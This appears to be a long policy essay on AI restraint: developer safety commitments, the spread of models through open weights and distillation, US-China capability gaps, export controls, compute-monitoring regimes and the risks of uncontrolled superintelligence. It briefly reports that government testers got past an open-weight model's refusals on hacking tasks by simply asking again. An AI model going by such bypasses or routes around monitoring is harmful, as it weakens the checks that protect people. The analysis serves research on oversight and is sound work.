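Employees have probably done more than investors to make companies cautious. Over the summer, OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior figures who had led safety or mission work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that more of its researchers would leave if OpenAI did not pause. The clearest case is the halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which researchers got OpenAI to stop selling because they doubted it was safe.

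Anthropic has faced similar pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a rush towards self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, echoed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Nolan, some people in the industry credited the summer's pauses to the open letter on pacing that employees had signed. But the pauses also followed serious security failures, and either the letter or the failures could have caused them.

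Resignations put less pressure on a company if the most worried people leave first and less worried people replace them. Those who stay may also own shares whose value depends on the next model, and a stock market listing makes those shares much easier to value and sell. Staff can delay a release because managers need their skills and fear the publicity, but they have no formal vote on how fast the company trains its models.

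### Promises that depended on rivals

Companies made firmer promises when keeping them required little sacrifice. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop developing new models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In February 2025, when staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons, the company delayed its release by almost a week to run tests, although it was closing a funding round at a valuation of more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that Amodei called the decision painful. The tests showed that the model was less dangerous than staff had feared, so the company did not have to choose between breaking its policy and accepting a long delay.

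The third version of the policy, published in early 2026, weakened the promise to stop, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now commits only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI added a similar exception in 2025, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without such safeguards. In August 2026 it was rewriting its framework again, just as Astra approached the framework's critical level. Most of the document dated from 2023, so it may well have needed revision, but a limit does not firmly bind a company that can rewrite it on reaching it.

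Kaplan reasons like an actor in the earlier payoff table whose domestic reward for restraint is too small to justify holding back alone. Each company's exception also weakens the other's promise. If OpenAI may loosen its rules when a rival does, and Anthropic need only match its rivals, one careless competitor can release both from their commitments.

Anthropic also lobbied for milder measures than its chief executive called for in his essays. Under a draft bill that it had promoted in Congress, which leaked in October, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and testing. After criticism, the company promised to revise that part, and Amodei opposed broad limits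 on state law in his November essay.

Anthropic has nevertheless kept one expensive promise. It held to its two limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon responded by naming it a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. This shows that the company will accept a serious loss over how customers use its models. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept such a loss to build them more slowly, because slowing down, unlike refusing a customer, could let a rival take the technical lead.

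### Telling restraint from ordinary delay

AI models often arrive late for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but late that year Amodei said only that it would appear "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that OpenAI and Google were also struggling with delays and disappointing results. Pretraining alone can take months, so a six-week delay is normal even when a company isn't restraining itself.

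Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does this, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. A few internal records could show which was true in a particular case.

| Record | If the company gave something up | If the delay would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Plans written before the decision | Chips, data and code were ready on the original date | Something essential was late |
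| Computing logs | Chips stood idle or moved to safety work | Chips moved to other work on making models more capable |
| Use of unreleased models | Research on successors used them less | Research on successors used them as before |
| Staff lists | Researchers stayed in safety jobs after the delay | They soon went back, or new recruits took their old jobs |
| Sales forecasts | Managers expected to lose revenue and accepted it | The forecast did not change |

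Embedded evaluators could collect most of this information, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The evaluators could publish a training run's planned and actual start dates, and the share of computing power that went to safety, without explaining how the company trains its models. That would largely answer McCandlish's objection that disclosure helps rivals go faster.

Anthropic's own deadline offers an earlier test. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before then and Anthropic still waits, outsiders will be able to see that its caution is putting it at a disadvantage. If it starts on time, outsiders will need the evaluators to tell them whether the safety work was finished.

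## Does restraint at home survive when models spread within months?

Amodei thinks Anthropic lost a large part of its lead by withholding Mythos from February to June. How much that restraint achieves depends on how soon others have the same capabilities. If a free model can do the same things a few months later, the company has lost sales and the public has gained only a short delay. A president who slows American developers has a similar problem, because once a comparable model arrives from abroad, voters will ask what the country gained.

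### Why a model is harder to withhold than uranium

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only reactors and enrichment plants can make in sufficient quantity, and a supplier that gives some away has less left. An AI model is a file, so its owner can share a copy and still have the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the best open-weight models at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, but a few are enough to run it afterwards.

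AI models also have many more suppliers than nuclear material does. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. The chips that train the models are much more like nuclear material than the models are.

| | Weapons-grade material | Advanced AI chips | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | High: it takes a reactor or enrichment plant | High: it takes one of the world's most complex factories | Almost nothing |
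| Visibility | Inspectors can weigh and account for it | Big data centres are easy to find, small batches of chips are not | A copy can sit unnoticed on a drive |
| Suppliers | A few states | A few factories | Dozens of developers |
| Civilian use | Small: most power reactors use less enriched fuel | Very large | Very large, and the same model can write software or attack it |

Inspectors could account for South Africa's nuclear material after it destroyed its weapons, but a developer could not prove in the same way that it had given up a model. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves many copies and saved versions on many chips, and that nobody knows how to verify that all of them are gone. Restraint therefore works best before training begins, when the danger is still hypothetical and politicians have the least reason to act.

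### How capabilities spread

Models spread most directly when developers release their weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer of an open-weight model can no longer monitor or ban users. Users can also strip out its safeguards. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, the institute's testers simply asked again. Such models are also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

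Distillation requires only a stronger model's answers to many questions, not its weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also describes copying the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning and using the model to clean training data and grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic said in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Chinese academics object to calling this "theft". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

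A spy or a dishonest employee could also steal the weights. A thief would get the whole model at once, whereas distillation passes on only part of the model's ability.

Published and half-secret methods spread as well. DeepSeek developed a cheaper way for models to process long texts, and its Chinese competitor Z.ai adopted it, as Chan told a congressional committee. Secrecy slows this spread less than one might expect, because knowing that something is possible already helps a lot. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, notes that several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, seven months after its release.

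Finally, better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year according to estimates Barnett cites. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, matching it in two years would take about 11,000 chips at the low rate or 28 at the high one. The two rates call for very different policies, because a government can find 11,000 chips in one place but has little hope of finding every set of 28.

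### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements put the followers four to eight months behind the leaders, but they compare different things. One comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and several come from Epoch AI, including a figure for hacking in its *Open-weight models*.

| Measurement | Who is compared | Gap | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
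| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | General ability, combining many tests |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter standard | General ability, combining many tests |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 months | Five fields, including some unpublished tests |
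| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | Hacking |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 6 to 7 months | Hacking |

The four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because Epoch counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. The gap grows to six months if the open-weight model must score higher.

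The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found that the model performed like one eight months old. Developers can train for well-known public tests, which makes their models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

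Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. But people can like two models' answers equally even when the models differ greatly on difficult work. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, the leading Chinese open-weight model, on 41 known software flaws. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and that success rate is enough for a criminal who can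 keep trying.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability, which is what a government considering a pause needs to know. If a follower is where the leader was seven months ago but improves only half as fast as the leader did, it will need 14 months to reach today's frontier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to nine months as export controls and action against distillation take effect.

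### What diffusion does to the payoffs

Diffusion can change three numbers in the earlier payoff table, which changes how large the domestic reward, *b*, must be for restraint to be an actor's better choice.

| | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone | *b* needed if the rival holds back | *b* needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diffusion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
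| Outsiders catch up | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A lead is also worth less | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A laggard can also copy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If developers elsewhere catch up while the United States and China both hold back, joint restraint is worth only 2, the same as if both had raced. Even a perfectly enforced treaty would then give them nothing beyond their rewards at home. Each would need a domestic reward of more than 2 to hold back, however much it trusted the other.

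But if others soon have whatever the winner builds, winning is also worth less. When the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, an actor again needs a reward of only 1 to hold back if its rival does. Copying also makes falling behind less harmful. If holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0, a reward of 1 is enough even when the rival races. A president with a reward of 1.5 would then hold back without any trust that China would do the same. In the original game, the same president would have had to think China was more likely than not to hold back too.

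The spread of models can therefore weaken both restraint and the motive to race. It weakens restraint most if outsiders can keep advancing after the leaders stop. It weakens the motive to race most if outsiders can only match what the leaders have already done.

It may also change *b* itself. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Customers of a company that delays its next model can therefore switch to these models, which makes delay more expensive.

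A lead would keep its value if the leader kept its best models to itself, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query. Epoch expects the companies with the most computing power to gain the most from using AI in their own research. If that research speeds up enough, the payoff for racing alone could rise above 4 even as older models spread widely.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

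ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would be unlikely to keep its pace and take the lead if the US slowed down, contrary to what politicians who oppose a slowdown usually assume. According to the article, Chinese developers make much of their progress by following closely behind American ones. They distil American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy specialised training data once it has become cheap. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not do any of this.

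Much of that estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculated that the American advantage in computing power alone should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of it. If American companies waited another six months to release each model, Chinese developers would have six months less of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Delaying release does little to slow the company itself and may therefore do more to slow its followers.

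The evidence on distillation is thin, however. Measuring its effect properly would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks the effect of distillation has been oversold and that Chinese progress would continue without it. If Beren is right, an American slowdown would slow China much less than ChinaTalk expects.

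Even if Chinese developers progress by following American ones, a halt lasting years could still end the American lead. Chinese developers could learn from the last American models released, catch up, and then continue more slowly on their own.

American companies are trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Hindustan Times reports that these measures might cost the company 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. The defences protect its lead, but they may also push Chinese developers to become independent. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden his AI division to distil other companies' models, arguing that copying could close the gap but would hardly let China overtake. If the United States cuts China off more completely now, a later American slowdown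 would do less to slow China.

A longer lead would give Washington more room to slow down, but politicians might never use it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead the US would need before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the obstacle is largely psychological, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. A president who always fears being overtaken will never believe that holding back alone could be worth more than 0 in the payoff table.

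### What chips still decide

A developer needs chips to test ideas, train large models and serve customers, so copying does not make up for a severe shortage of them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. This puts the United States ahead by less time than the ratio might suggest, because each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last.

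By the Institute for Progress's figures, having 16 times the computing power gives a lead of 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose about a quarter of that lead. A cap on computing power may therefore shorten the American lead by less than the cap's opponents fear.

Export controls work because a few companies' factories make nearly all of the best chips, using specialised memory and lithography machines from a handful of suppliers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) finds that the controls have substantially slowed China, although officials repeatedly took months to close loopholes. It also explains that good Chinese models keep appearing because controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still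 gather enough for one impressive model, but it has fewer left for experiments and customers.

Chinese companies have also found chips elsewhere. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. If the government enforces it well, the rule will close one of the largest gaps in the controls.

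Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's near-parity to talent, loopholes and distillation. The company competes with Chinese developers and so gains from the controls, but the measured gaps and the American advantage in computing power fit its account reasonably well.

Better training methods will make the advantage less reliable. If they cut the computing power needed threefold each year, the low estimate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power needs about two and a half years to train a model as good as the leader's today. If they cut it sixtyfold, the high estimate, the developer needs about eight months. Export controls can delay others for roughly that long, or less if they acquire more chips. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, as American chip makers often argue. A second supply chain would give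 the United States less control over who has chips and any future inspectors more factories to watch.

### What inspectors could check

Barnett proposes that inspectors monitor chips rather than models, because they would struggle to tell military models from civilian ones. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that would let developers build more capable models with less computing power. People could keep using existing models, so businesses that depend on AI would lose little at first.

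Monitors would have to tell training apart from ordinary use without exposing commercial or military secrets. The technology for this exists only as prototypes and demonstrations, and would have to withstand governments' attempts to defeat it. If neither side trusted the monitors, inspectors could check that the chips were switched off, but the owners would earn nothing from them while they were off.

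The plan also has to account for chips outside the monitored buildings. Satellite pictures, electricity use and sales records can help find large sites, but small sites could still train a large model together over the internet if current research on distributed training succeeds. Governments might also refuse to open military data centres, and each would suspect the other of hiding chips there.

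Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors counted missiles and warheads, which don't become more powerful when someone publishes a better method. A limit on computing power has to keep falling as training becomes more efficient, and every reduction brings smaller data centres and more owners under inspection. Inspecting chips could support an agreement for some years, but for longer only if governments also slowed the research that lets developers train models with fewer chips. That would be much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to question scientists about their work.

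### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who works at MIRI, an organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligence, describes four ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI later. Chips could spread too widely for anyone to track. Better training methods could make limits on computing power useless. Somebody could build a model so dangerous that governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Restraint could also become politically impossible because society depends on AI, companies lobby against limits, or rivals refuse inspection.

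These changes differ in how easily a government could undo them. Barnett considers company influence and a refusal to accept inspectors reversible, and much of the spread of hardware difficult to reverse. Discoveries about more efficient training and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to take back. An election can replace a government that opposed limits, but the new one cannot recall a file from thousands of computers or make researchers forget a method. Waiting for voters to demand restraint may therefore take too long.

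Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments would record where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location. They would discourage sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. They would keep chip production concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin sharing information with rivals. None of this would slow AI by itself, and a politician could support it without deciding whether a slowdown is necessary.

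The case for acting early is strong when a step is cheap and its omission would be hard to fix later, as with keeping records of chips. It is weaker when the precaution itself does harm. For example, steering everyone towards a few large data centres would give their owners more power over customers and more influence in politics, and Barnett lists company influence among the threats to restraint.

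The plan also relies on today's models being safe enough for anyone to use. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a more dangerous successor. If the models that already speed up Anthropic's research can do that, monitors would have to watch how companies use AI as well as how they train it, which Barnett admits would be far harder.

### Preparing for models that will spread anyway

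Some researchers would put most of the effort into helping society withstand misuse and accidents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and institutions will determine how fast it changes the world. Resilience could mean repairing software faster, making it harder to obtain the ingredients of a biological weapon, or keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. These measures help whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or a stolen copy, and they don't depend on a rival keeping its promises.

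Part of the case against drastic restrictions is that they may be the wrong policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If AI changes society over decades, governments have time to adapt, and strict controls could do more harm than good. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

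Attackers adopt technology less cautiously than hospitals do. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes the dispute over whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says defences that stop one attack can stop millions. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

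Resilience may also offer little protection against a superintelligent system that nobody controls, which is the danger that most worries supporters of a halt. Better software and stocked hospitals would help more against criminals who use AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about jobs in 2035 and still underestimate how far AI could change human life.

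Governments can combine the two approaches. UK AISI treats the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the most capable closed models. A company that gives its new model to defenders first, and to everyone else months later, makes use of that time even though the capability will eventually spread. Stronger defences also make it less dangerous to fall behind a rival, so a leader needs less domestic reward to hold back alone.
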